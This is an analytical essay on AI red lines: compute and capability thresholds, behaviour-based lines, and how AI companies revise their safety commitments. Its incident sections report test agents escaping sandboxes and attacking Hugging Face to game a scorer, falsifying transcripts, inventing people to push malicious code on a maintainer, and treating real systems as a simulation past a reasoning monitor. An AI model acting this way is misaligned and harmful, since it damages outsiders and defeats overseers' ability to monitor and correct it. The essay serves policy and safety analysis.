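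Even at the lowest rate, a fixed limit quickly becomes less effective. After three years, a developer could use 27 times less compute than the EU's threshold and still match a model that was at the threshold when the period began. The compute needed may fall more slowly for small models, since some algorithmic improvements seem to help mainly at large scale. Researchers can't easily determine the rate because experiments on the largest models are prohibitively expensive.

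Improving efficiency is a reason to lower the limit, while growth in the largest training runs is a reason to raise it. If those runs keep growing about 4.5-fold a year, a limit that starts at 10²⁵ would have to rise to about 9 × 10²⁶ in three years to keep covering only the leading models. To keep covering the same level of capability, it would have to fall to 3.7 × 10²³ over the same period, even at the lowest rate of efficiency improvement. The two figures differ by a factor of almost 2,500, so lawmakers can't update the limit sensibly until they decide which purpose it serves.

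Erben and colleagues favour a compute threshold that follows the leading models. Lowering the threshold would bring in many old systems, and a capability may become less dangerous as society builds defences against it. They would deal with the spread of older capabilities mainly by other means. This approach works if danger comes mainly from new capabilities, but it works badly if a fixed level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice make a weapon, stays dangerous however many models have reached it.

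An early version of California's SB 1047 tied the limit to capability. It covered any model trained with enough compute that developers could reasonably expect it to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. That would have kept the limit from drifting away from capability, but developers would have had to estimate a model's performance to know whether the law applied, which is the problem that using compute was meant to avoid. The final version used a fixed number.

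Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a compromise in which an expert panel would lower the limit whenever a model reached a given score on broad tests with less compute than earlier models needed. Between revisions, developers would still have a simple numerical limit. The panel would have to work quickly, because if compute efficiency improves sixfold a year, a year's delay leaves the limit six times too high.

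### Compute the limits leave out

A developer can also make a model more capable by using more computation when it answers, such as by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much computation per answer usually reduces the training computation needed by a factor of about 100. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations could match one trained with 10²⁶, at least on tasks that benefit from extra attempts. None of the regimes Ansari examined imposes any obligation based on this later computation.

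Barnett notes that if a model needs enormous computation at run time to become dangerous, that computation may be available only in large data centres that governments would already be monitoring. But a model that needs tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a handful, so anyone who wanted to make a few dangerous queries, rather than serve millions of customers, might need little hardware.

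Distillation causes a different problem because it lets a developer train a new model partly on the outputs of an existing one, and so get some of the benefit of the original training without repeating it. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators allow for up to a tenfold reduction in training compute when a developer reuses a model in ways like this. They also find it unclear whether the American order counted fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, and propose counting it once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. Each correction makes the total a better guide to capability but harder for an outsider to calculate.

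A more capable model can use less training compute than a less capable one. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its less capable predecessor, GPT-4.5. A limit set between their totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. Erben and colleagues had warned that compute limits would fail as a preventive tool if companies kept improving existing base models with further training that used little compute, though they saw no sign of this at the time. One pair of models doesn't establish a trend, and a much lower limit could still cover both.

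### A poor proxy or a first filter

The dispute over compute as a proxy for risk developed in 2024. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that compute thresholds are shortsighted. In Ansari's summary, she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that thresholds ignore improvements developers make after training. When California's governor vetoed SB 1047 that September, he similarly asked whether the law should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks.

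In May 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended a more limited use of compute in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They would use it only as a first filter, as Koessler's work on risk thresholds also recommends, and use test results to help determine what safeguards a model needs. On this view, if a weak model exceeds the limit, its developer has to do some unnecessary testing but little else.

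Hooker's criticism therefore applies most to the filter's other kind of error, in which a dangerous model falls below the limit. How often this happens depends on the danger. Erben and colleagues report that compute predicts well how accurately a model guesses the next token, and predicts average scores across many tests less closely. It does not reliably predict performance on any single task, yet the dangers that worry governments often involve particular skills, such as virology. Raman and colleagues warn that small, specialised AI tools may also cause significant harm, and a limit designed for the largest general models would rarely cover them.

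Later work has narrowed the gap between the two sides. Pistillo and Villalobos accept that compute thresholds are imprecise and try to fix them, while Ansari considers them useful for a first screening but insufficient once a model is in use. In a 2025 study for the Commission, Heim and three co-authors concede that the link between initial training and capability has weakened, but they still call compute the best measure available before release.

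### Lines drawn on the company

Some lawmakers also consider the developer's revenue. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ operations to define the models it covers, but imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites initial training compute as an example of a proxy that can go wrong, and notes that regulators also use thresholds based on revenue or spending.

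Accountants already audit revenue, and a company can't reduce it by changing how it trains a model. A rule that applies to the whole company can also cover its security, its use of AI in research, and models it never releases. Such a rule is less likely to become obsolete when a new training method appears.

But revenue is an even less direct proxy for danger than compute. A start-up that earns $50 million a year could train a model as dangerous as its largest rivals' models and avoid the heaviest duties. A government laboratory might have no revenue. Companies with high revenue would carry those duties for every covered model, including ones that posed little risk.

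A fixed spending limit also allows more capable models over time. With efficiency tripling each year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $3.7 million in three years at constant chip prices, and less if chips became cheaper. A dollar limit can therefore stop covering a given capability sooner than a limit on operations.

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. This standard rises automatically as the field advances. But a competitor's release could change whether a developer meets it, and evaluators would have to agree on the tests.

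### Compute and capability compared

Whether to base a line on compute or capability depends on what happens when a model crosses it. If the company only has to notify the authorities and test the model, an arbitrary compute threshold does little harm, and early notice is valuable. If training must stop, a fixed compute limit could do serious harm by forbidding a harmless model that needs a lot of compute or permitting a dangerous one that an efficient developer trained with less.

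Supporters of a ban still have a reason to prefer a compute ceiling, which applies before a model exists. Barnett argues that once a developer has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, other states may never be able to verify that every copy is gone. The leading downloadable models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A capability test that identifies a dangerous model after training would come too late to prevent this verification problem.

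A ceiling chosen for that reason needs to be well below the point where danger might begin, and it needs protection from becoming too lax as training grows more efficient. Barnett thinks that governments that want to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research on training efficiency. Officials might need to track researchers and interview them regularly about their work. This would be far more intrusive than counting operations, and much less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

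Capability tests can detect the effects of distillation, better tools and longer reasoning, which a compute total misses. But testers may fail to bring out a model's full ability, and, as Al Ramiah and colleagues argue, tests for known dangers can't rule out unknown ones. Test results are also more open to dispute, as Anthropic found in biology, whereas two honest engineers with the same records would give similar estimates of a model's training compute.

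Heim and Koessler would use training compute to decide who must test their models, and the test results to help decide which safeguards apply. This uses the strengths of both measures, but leaves a growing number of capable models below the compute threshold that nobody is required to test. Regulators would need to examine some of those models too, because otherwise they might not learn that a dangerous level of capability could now be reached with less compute than the threshold.

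## Lines drawn on behaviour

Limits on compute and capability both concern what a system might do, while a behaviour-based line forbids an act, such as breaking into a computer without its owner's permission. A person's skill at picking locks may improve gradually, but they either break into a house or they don't. If AI is similar, a line drawn on acts can stay sharp however smoothly abilities grow.

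The chance of an act can still rise smoothly. If a model breaks into a real computer once in 10,000 runs, a developer that runs it 100 times will probably never see this happen, while one that runs it 50,000 times almost certainly will. The first crossing is a clear event, but its date depends on both the model and how much people use it.

### What the proposals forbid

The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* proposes five such lines. It came out of the March 2024 meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists.

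| Red line | What no AI system should do | Wording that needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | What counts as approval |
| Power seeking | Act to unduly increase its power and influence | "Unduly" |
| Weapons | Substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | "Substantially" |
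| Cyberattack | Be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | "Serious" and "equivalent" |
| Deception | Be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines | "Consistently" |

Three of the five forbid *being able* to do something, so on a literal reading they are capability lines. The difference matters for replication because laboratory studies have shown that some models can copy themselves when told to. Those models would be over a line on ability even if none of them had ever copied itself on its own initiative.

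The scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The statement also calls for governments to register large training runs and to admit foreign AI systems to their markets only if the exporting country enforces the lines.

Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the World Economic Forum's paper on red lines, is concerned mainly with the burden of proof. In a statement to the US Senate, he argued that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe. The essay *Red lines* (2025) argues that red lines would make this workable. Words like "safety" and "harm" are too vague to regulate, but people can describe specific behaviour that is obviously unacceptable, and a developer can then try to show that its system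 will not behave that way. *Stuart Russell IASEAI AMA*, a summary of a question-and-answer session, reports that he wants regulators to approve systems before release, as inspectors do with buildings, instead of fining companies after a disaster. IDAIS took the same position in Beijing and repeated it at a later meeting in Venice, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

Under Russell's proposal, a developer would be in breach as soon as it released a system without adequate proof, even if the system never did anything wrong. Regulators would have to judge what counts as adequate. The Beijing statement mentions rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs, but nobody has produced such a proof for a large language model. Tests can only put an upper limit on how often something happens. A developer that sees no break-ins in *n* independent runs can be 95%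 confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show a rate below one in a million, it would need about three million clean runs under conditions like those of real use.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security. Its examples of red lines on behaviour include releasing uncontrolled agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, and developing systems that people can't immediately shut down if they lose control of them, though it doesn't endorse a particular list.

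These examples, too, are mostly about the kinds of system that developers may build or release. The campaign's organisers have a good reason for this. Segerie, who helped lead the campaign, said at its launch that the goal was "not to react after a major incident occurs" (quoted in Holo's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity*, 2025). A rule against an act is easier to apply than a rule against an ability, but regulators can't enforce it until the act has happened. Three sets of incidents in the summer of 2026 showed how a rule against an act might work.

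### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Agents, many of them stuck on those 198, began leaving one another messages and got onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they took over parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

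Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. The agents seem to have been looking mainly for information about the test's automated scorer, to trick it into passing them. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical.

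A simple rule against breaking into other people's computers would clearly have covered the agents' attack on Hugging Face. It is less clear that the attack crossed the Beijing line on cyberattack, which requires serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Security expert Bruce Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces a finding that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently connected with the test.

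The line on deception is also hard to apply. Wijk and his colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they checked. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. In both accounts, the agents were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer, whereas the Beijing line concerns deceiving designers and regulators.

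Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but Hugging Face didn't know which model was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. OpenAI didn't connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July, after an alert about their activity inside its systems.

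OpenAI could have acted earlier. According to OpenAI, in late May one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents in the same kind of test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut the service down, made some changes and restarted the tests two days later. The next day, the agents were back on the internet.

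### Incidents at AISI and Anthropic

Later that month, the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a simulated network attack 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that in 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

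Most people would call inventing false identities deception, but the Beijing line on deception covers only an agent's designers and regulators, and the maintainer was neither. The agent also caused no losses, so it did not cross the line on cyberattack. A rule meant to cover this case would have to forbid deceiving anyone, and forbid attempted attacks as well as successful ones.

AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour. However, the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and the monitoring that caught it was for general security, not for watching the test.

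Anthropic found its own incidents by reviewing old records, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Among 141,006 test runs, it found six in which models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, the earliest in April. One model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything.

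The first review missed some records. In August, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and reported no further cases as serious as these four.

| Incident | Who noticed first | Delay before the people running the test knew | Immediate response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The victim | 9 days | OpenAI stopped the test, and five days later stopped training the main model involved |
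| AISI | AISI's security staff | About 3 days | AISI ended every run within an hour |
| Anthropic, first three | Anthropic, in a review | Up to 3 months | Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests the same day |
| Anthropic, fourth | Anthropic, in a further search | About 7 months | Anthropic widened its search |

The acts were clear-cut, but people were often slow to find out about them. US Rep. Casar's office (2026) wrote in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. A line drawn on acts is therefore only as reliable as the monitoring used to detect them. Quiet attacks on poorly defended organisations may go unnoticed, even though noisy attacks on companies with good security will come to light.

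### What a model believed and who was responsible

OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, but they differed in how much access they had given the agents. OpenAI's agents got past controls meant to keep them offline. AISI had connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools, and hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone. Anthropic had instructed its models to break into a machine and told them in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected.

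In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of its models' alignment, meaning their tendency to behave as their developers intend. Similarly, if a security guard agreed to test a building's locks and broke into the building next door because the company gave him the wrong address, most people would blame the company, even though he broke in without permission.

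After a longer investigation, Anthropic (2026) withdrew that judgement. It now thinks Mythos 5, which published the malicious package, dismissed strong evidence that the internet it was using was real. When researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the model was not in a simulation, it acknowledged a greater risk of real harm but carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise.

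Anthropic changed its mind about what its models had done wrong, even though it had complete records of what they did and wrote and could examine their internal activity. A regulator with less access would find it even harder to apply a rule that depended on what a model knew or intended. Other ambiguities start in training. OpenAI notes that developers sometimes want an agent to find a shortcut, which makes it difficult to separate cheating from ingenuity.

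Lawmakers could avoid most of these questions by making the developer or tester responsible whatever the model believed, as some laws hold factories responsible for chemical leaks regardless of fault. The line would then be that no AI system may enter a computer without permission from the computer's owner. OpenAI and Anthropic would both have crossed it, and the error in Anthropic's set-up would be no defence. The rule would be easy to apply once the facts were known, but it would treat a careless test of a well-behaved model the same as a careful test of a reckless one.

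Existing law comes close to such a rule for people. Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American law against hacking. He also asked how the attack differed from the Morris worm, an experimental program that escaped onto the early internet in 1988. The courts convicted the worm's author under the same law. Schneier suggested that the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had been Chinese. If he is right, the response to the same act depends on whose system committed it, and a line agreed in advance is supposed to prevent that.

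### Models that think they are in a test

Russell's proposal depends on tests before release, but a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. People usually worry that a dangerous model will behave well while it is being watched. The Anthropic incidents also show the opposite problem. A model that mistakes the real world for a test may do things it would otherwise avoid, or may use the idea of a test as an excuse.

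Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their results don't show how often they would do the same on the real internet. A regulator could read the 30% as a serious failure or as mostly harmless play.

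A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that its actions might have done harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. One of Anthropic's automated monitors, which reads models' reasoning to detect sabotage and recklessness, would have missed the incident because it also accepted the model's argument that the situation was simulated.

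Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. A developer asked to prove that its system won't cross a line can test only the situations it thinks of, and Anthropic's tests had never included an exercise that both mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution. The company has since added one, but thinks other gaps probably remain.

### Whether an event moves institutions

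Supporters of behaviour-based lines can reply that a real event prompts action, whereas people would only argue about what a test score means. The summer's incidents partly support this. Within five days of linking its agents to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the main model involved. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records and discover the earlier break-ins. Anthropic also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security before it resumed testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (2026). OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, also mentions a temporary halt in training.

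OpenAI later paused other work, starting with the two-week training pause in August. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run bypassed a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or use that involved tools. The Associated Press instead linked this second pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites.

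But an event doesn't always lead to action. OpenAI's staff saw agents cross a plausible line in May and again in June, and the tests continued. The company responded on a large scale only after the agents harmed an outsider who made the attack public. Publicity may therefore have mattered more than the act itself. If so, requiring developers to report such acts promptly might achieve more than merely forbidding them.

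Test results can also prompt action, as they did when OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company acted on the test results without waiting for harm to outsiders. It may have taken them more seriously because of the events of July, so the case is evidence for both sides.

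In each case, the companies decided for themselves what to stop and for how long. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also asked outside investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which left out most of the missed warnings. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. These could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A binding rule could require a developer to keep a model switched off until investigators had finished, but this would give developers a strong reason to avoid voluntary searches of their own records for incidents, like the one Anthropic carried out.

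One of the investigators, writing in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. The harm was small enough for Hugging Face to repair, and OpenAI could still switch the agents off. People can learn from a first crossing only if both conditions hold. If the first crossing were instead an agent that copied itself beyond anyone's reach, or a release of a dangerous pathogen, people would recognise it just as clearly but respond too late to undo it.

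## Whether a line needs a natural break to hold

If crossing a line even once could do irreversible harm, people have to draw it earlier, at a level where nothing special happens. They then need a reason to stop there and not slightly further on. One view is that people hold only to limits that already stand out. The other is that they can agree to treat an ordinary place as special, and that keeping to the limit matters more than where it is.

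### Rivers and birthdays

Schelling gave the argument for the first view in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Each side in a conflict has to guess where the other will stop giving way. Troops who retreat to a river can expect the enemy to believe they will make a stand there, because it is the obvious place to stop. If they retreat a mile past it, the enemy has no reason to think they won't retreat another. Schelling reasoned similarly about poison gas. Both sides in a war can understand "no gas" without discussing it, whereas "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom.

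A limit of 60 points on a test of AI ability doesn't mark a natural break, so if a developer whose model scores 61 asks what is wrong with that score, nobody has a good answer.

The same book contains a strong example for the second view, a real break that people made. Schelling argued that a small nuclear weapon need not differ much in its effects from conventional explosives, and that a shared tradition of not using nuclear weapons sets them apart.

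Voting ages are a more ordinary case. Nobody becomes a competent citizen overnight, but where the voting age is 18, officials don't argue with someone who is a month short of it. A birth certificate settles the matter, and the person only has to wait. Countries sometimes change the age. The United States lowered it from 21 to 18 in 1971, after campaigners pointed out that the army could already draft men at 18. Since 18 was already an established line, Americans moved from one focal point to another instead of lowering the age a month at a time.

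### Fences on a slippery slope

Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) explains how an arbitrary line can hold. In its example, someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to commit murder, and repeats the offer each time he accepts. Gandhi would be content to end up 5% less reluctant, so he takes five pills. But he then cares slightly less about non-violence than he did at first, so he is content to lose another 5%, and if nothing stops him he ends up a murderer.

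Alexander's solution is for Gandhi to commit to stopping at five pills before he takes the first. He could swear an oath, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who would destroy them if he took a sixth. Five is arbitrary, but his commitment gives it a special status that six lacks.

This reasoning holds only if the slope is real, meaning that each step changes people's willingness or ability to resist the next. People also have to commit themselves before they start to slide, and the commitment has to be credible, which is why the friend is useful.

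A line is also more likely to hold if it is easy to pick out. Alexander describes playing a computer game when he has work the next day. Ten more minutes never seem to matter much, so if he chooses between stopping at midnight and at 12:10, he will choose 12:10. If midnight is the only time he could credibly stop, he is choosing between stopping then and playing all night. Someone who first thinks about stopping at 12:01 might do better to stop at the end of the current turn than at 12:10, because the end of a turn stands out more. A conventional line can therefore hold without a natural break, though some conventional lines work better than others.

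Groups face a similar problem. Alexander imagines a country where 49% of people hate religion and the rest belong to 51 small faiths of 1% each. If the faiths let the government ban three of them, the remaining 48% are outnumbered. All the faiths would do better to defend one another from the start, even those they dislike. But he accepts that exceptions can last if tradition makes them recognisable. Some European countries have banned Holocaust denial for years without going on to ban other unpopular opinions.

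AI development plausibly meets the first condition. Each new model brings in customers and investment that a company would lose by stopping, and gives rivals a model to catch up with. The other conditions are harder to meet, as one proposal shows.

### A halt at two months

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes halting development when METR's 50% time horizon reaches two months, roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper without AI that would be accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An independent body would decide whether a model had reached the line. It concedes that two months is "somewhat arbitrary" but defends the principle of making a concrete commitment beforehand. If the horizon doubled every three and a half months, companies and governments would have about two years to prepare.

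The proposal would first need to define "two months". Two months of working time is about 350 hours, while two months round the clock is about 1,460, or about four times as long. At the proposal's own rate of progress, the choice of definition would move the halt by seven months.

Testers would also need much longer tasks. METR said in May 2026 that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. To extend the scale, it would have to time skilled people on projects that last for months. Having three people attempt each of 20 two-month projects would take ten person-years of work. Testers would also need access to unreleased models.

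Even then, the result would be uncertain. Suppose the evaluators estimated a horizon of two months, with a range of one to four months. Seven months of progress would fit inside that range. The drafters would have to decide in advance whether a halt applied when the top of the range reached two months or only when the bottom did.

The company closest to the line would have the strongest reason to move it. It could argue that the tasks were unrepresentative, or that three months would be just as safe. Its government might agree if a rival state were close behind. Others would want to move the line earlier. One commenter on the proposal preferred to stop at once, because each new model makes a later pause harder and because companies and countries may not stop when the time comes. The writer agreed that this would be ideal but thought people would more easily accept a line in the future.

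That reply fits Alexander's advice to commit early, when the losses from stopping are still far off. But the writer also suggested that two months might be too permissive. If even supporters of the line would prefer another number, opponents can more easily treat the line as negotiable.

### Acting when nobody can rule out a crossing

Anthropic and OpenAI have sometimes treated a threshold as crossed when uncertain test results meant they could no longer rule it out. This turns the line into a zone, which starts where a company can no longer show that a model lacks the dangerous ability and ends where it can show that the model has it. A cautious company applies its safeguards at the start of the zone.

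Hong's laboratory trial of novices was consistent with both a doubling of success and no effect. If the line were at a doubling, then given this result, a company that waited for proof would do nothing, while a company that acted unless it could rule out a doubling would apply safeguards.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, uses the term "grey zone" for the gap between being unable to rule out a high risk and having compelling evidence of it. A model or a whole field can pass through this zone quickly or stay in it for a long time. OpenAI took 25 days to go from being unable to rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cyberattack to concluding that it had. Anthropic applied its stronger biological safeguards in May 2025, and nine months later, according to Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), it still lacked compelling evidence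 that the risk was high.

Acting at the bottom of the zone works well if the response is not too burdensome. A company that applies filters too early annoys some customers. But if the response is a pause, the company has a strong incentive to conclude that it can rule out a crossing. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the abilities that would have triggered its most demanding safeguards. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

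An Anthropic survey shows how this pressure could matter. The company asked 16 technical staff whether Claude Opus 4.6, given better supporting software, could probably replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do so. Anthropic then followed up with the five who had given the more worrying answers. It found that they had either judged a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and it concluded that none of the 16 believed the model could replace a researcher.

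Anthropic had some reason to check the five, because several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, but it mentioned no similar check on the eleven. If a company re-examines only the answers that would trigger a burdensome response, it will correct mistakes in only one direction.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind, a commitment that Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) calls a "binary trigger". In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this promise with more flexible responses.

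Anthropic gave three connected reasons: the ambiguity of its thresholds weakened the public case that the risks were serious, American politics had turned against regulation, and one company alone might find it impossible to provide the safeguards it had planned for more capable models. For example, the research organisation RAND had described a level of security meant to withstand the most capable state hackers, but judged that nobody could currently achieve it. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

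The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also requires reports on overall risk every three to six months and a roadmap of nonbinding public safety goals.

Karnofsky goes further than the company's announcement. He now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single line to come early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act. He argues that if Anthropic paused alone while the evidence was still ambiguous, it would look alarmist and its rivals would gain staff and funding. He accepts that a good rigid promise can help prevent later mistakes, but he distrusts such promises in general because a bad one makes it harder to do the right thing.

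GovAI points out that the pledge was always weaker than it seemed. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second let it do so if another developer was about to reach one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. GovAI's analysts were at first rather negative about the new policy but became more positive, because they thought it more honest to drop a promise than to keep one the company would not follow. They still worry that other companies will copy the retreat but not the new reports. They add that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

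Others were less forgiving. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, METR's director, Chris Painter, welcomed the reports but warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger could rise gradually without any single moment that sets off an alarm. A commenter on Karnofsky's article wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, so he considered the change a broken promise, although the text had always allowed revisions. He had also predicted that Anthropic would weaken its next security standard before it had to meet it.

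The dispute is partly about whether Anthropic revised its pledge because its values had drifted or because it had learned more. In Alexander's story, the pills change what Gandhi wants and teach him nothing, so his earlier self is the better judge. Karnofsky claims that Anthropic understood the problem better in 2026 than in 2023, in which case its later judgement deserves more weight. Outsiders have trouble telling which happened, because a company that had merely become more commercial could offer the same reasons. Alexander's solution is to give someone else the power to impose a penalty, but nobody outside Anthropic had that power over its pledge. The revision took about a year of internal effort, but the company could still make it alone.

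A natural break would have solved only part of the problem. If everyone could have seen when models became dangerous, Anthropic would have had stronger evidence to show governments. But it would still have faced competitors who had made no promises and a security standard it could not meet.

### Lines redrawn as models approach

Anthropic had changed an earlier commitment, its 2023 promise to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that an October 2024 revision dropped this promise and that the main version history didn't mention this, although a linked comparison of the texts discussed it. Anthropic replied that its policy did define capability thresholds for the fourth level, but the original promise had been more specific. By July 2026, the changelog in Anthropic's policy listed nine versions,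 five of them from that year. Anyone who relies on a threshold therefore has to check which version applies, though the number of revisions doesn't show whether the policy became stricter or looser.

xAI's case is more suspicious. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that the company's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. The final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds. The order of events does not prove that Grok 4's results caused the change, but a developer that wanted to avoid its own line would have acted the same way.

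Critics on the forum where von Wendt asked about red lines in 2022 think people generally redraw such lines. One compared this to a reservoir whose managers lower the "do not drink below this line" sign whenever the water falls. He thought that every line people draw and then ignore makes the next one less useful, and that they might see even a deadly attack as just one more crossed line. He would prefer that people stop drawing lines unless governments are prepared to enforce them.

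Von Wendt disagreed. He argued that criminal law is still useful even though people commit murder, and that the public learns something when a company ignores or moves a line. He also thought red lines should govern what people do, such as releasing a model without specified tests, rather than describe a disaster that has already happened. But he agreed that people most needed enforcement. Another participant doubted that gradual progress would supply clear lines, because a model can do very well on tests long before it poses an extreme risk. Another reply was that governments should first make sure they can monitor AI systems and shut them down, whatever line they eventually choose.

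The critic's argument is strongest against lines with no agreed response. If a company announces a threshold and nothing happens when a model reaches it, other companies learn that they can ignore thresholds too. But if a company moves a published line, others can at least notice and object.

### How precisely companies specify their thresholds

Many AI companies define their danger thresholds too vaguely for anyone to show that they have moved them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their danger thresholds, and most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful".

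The responses were no clearer. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which users could get round them. Four companies scored 50% on having a clear policy to halt development if safeguards proved inadequate, and the other eight scored 25% or less. OpenAI and Anthropic both had clauses that let them take account of competitors with weaker safeguards, and the assessors thought these clauses could lower standards across the industry.

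These scores measure written promises rather than conduct, so a company with good practices could still score poorly. The assessors acknowledge that grading required judgement, and they assessed Anthropic's policy before its 2026 rewrite. Still, a company that combined the best existing provision on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could already write less vague policies than they have.

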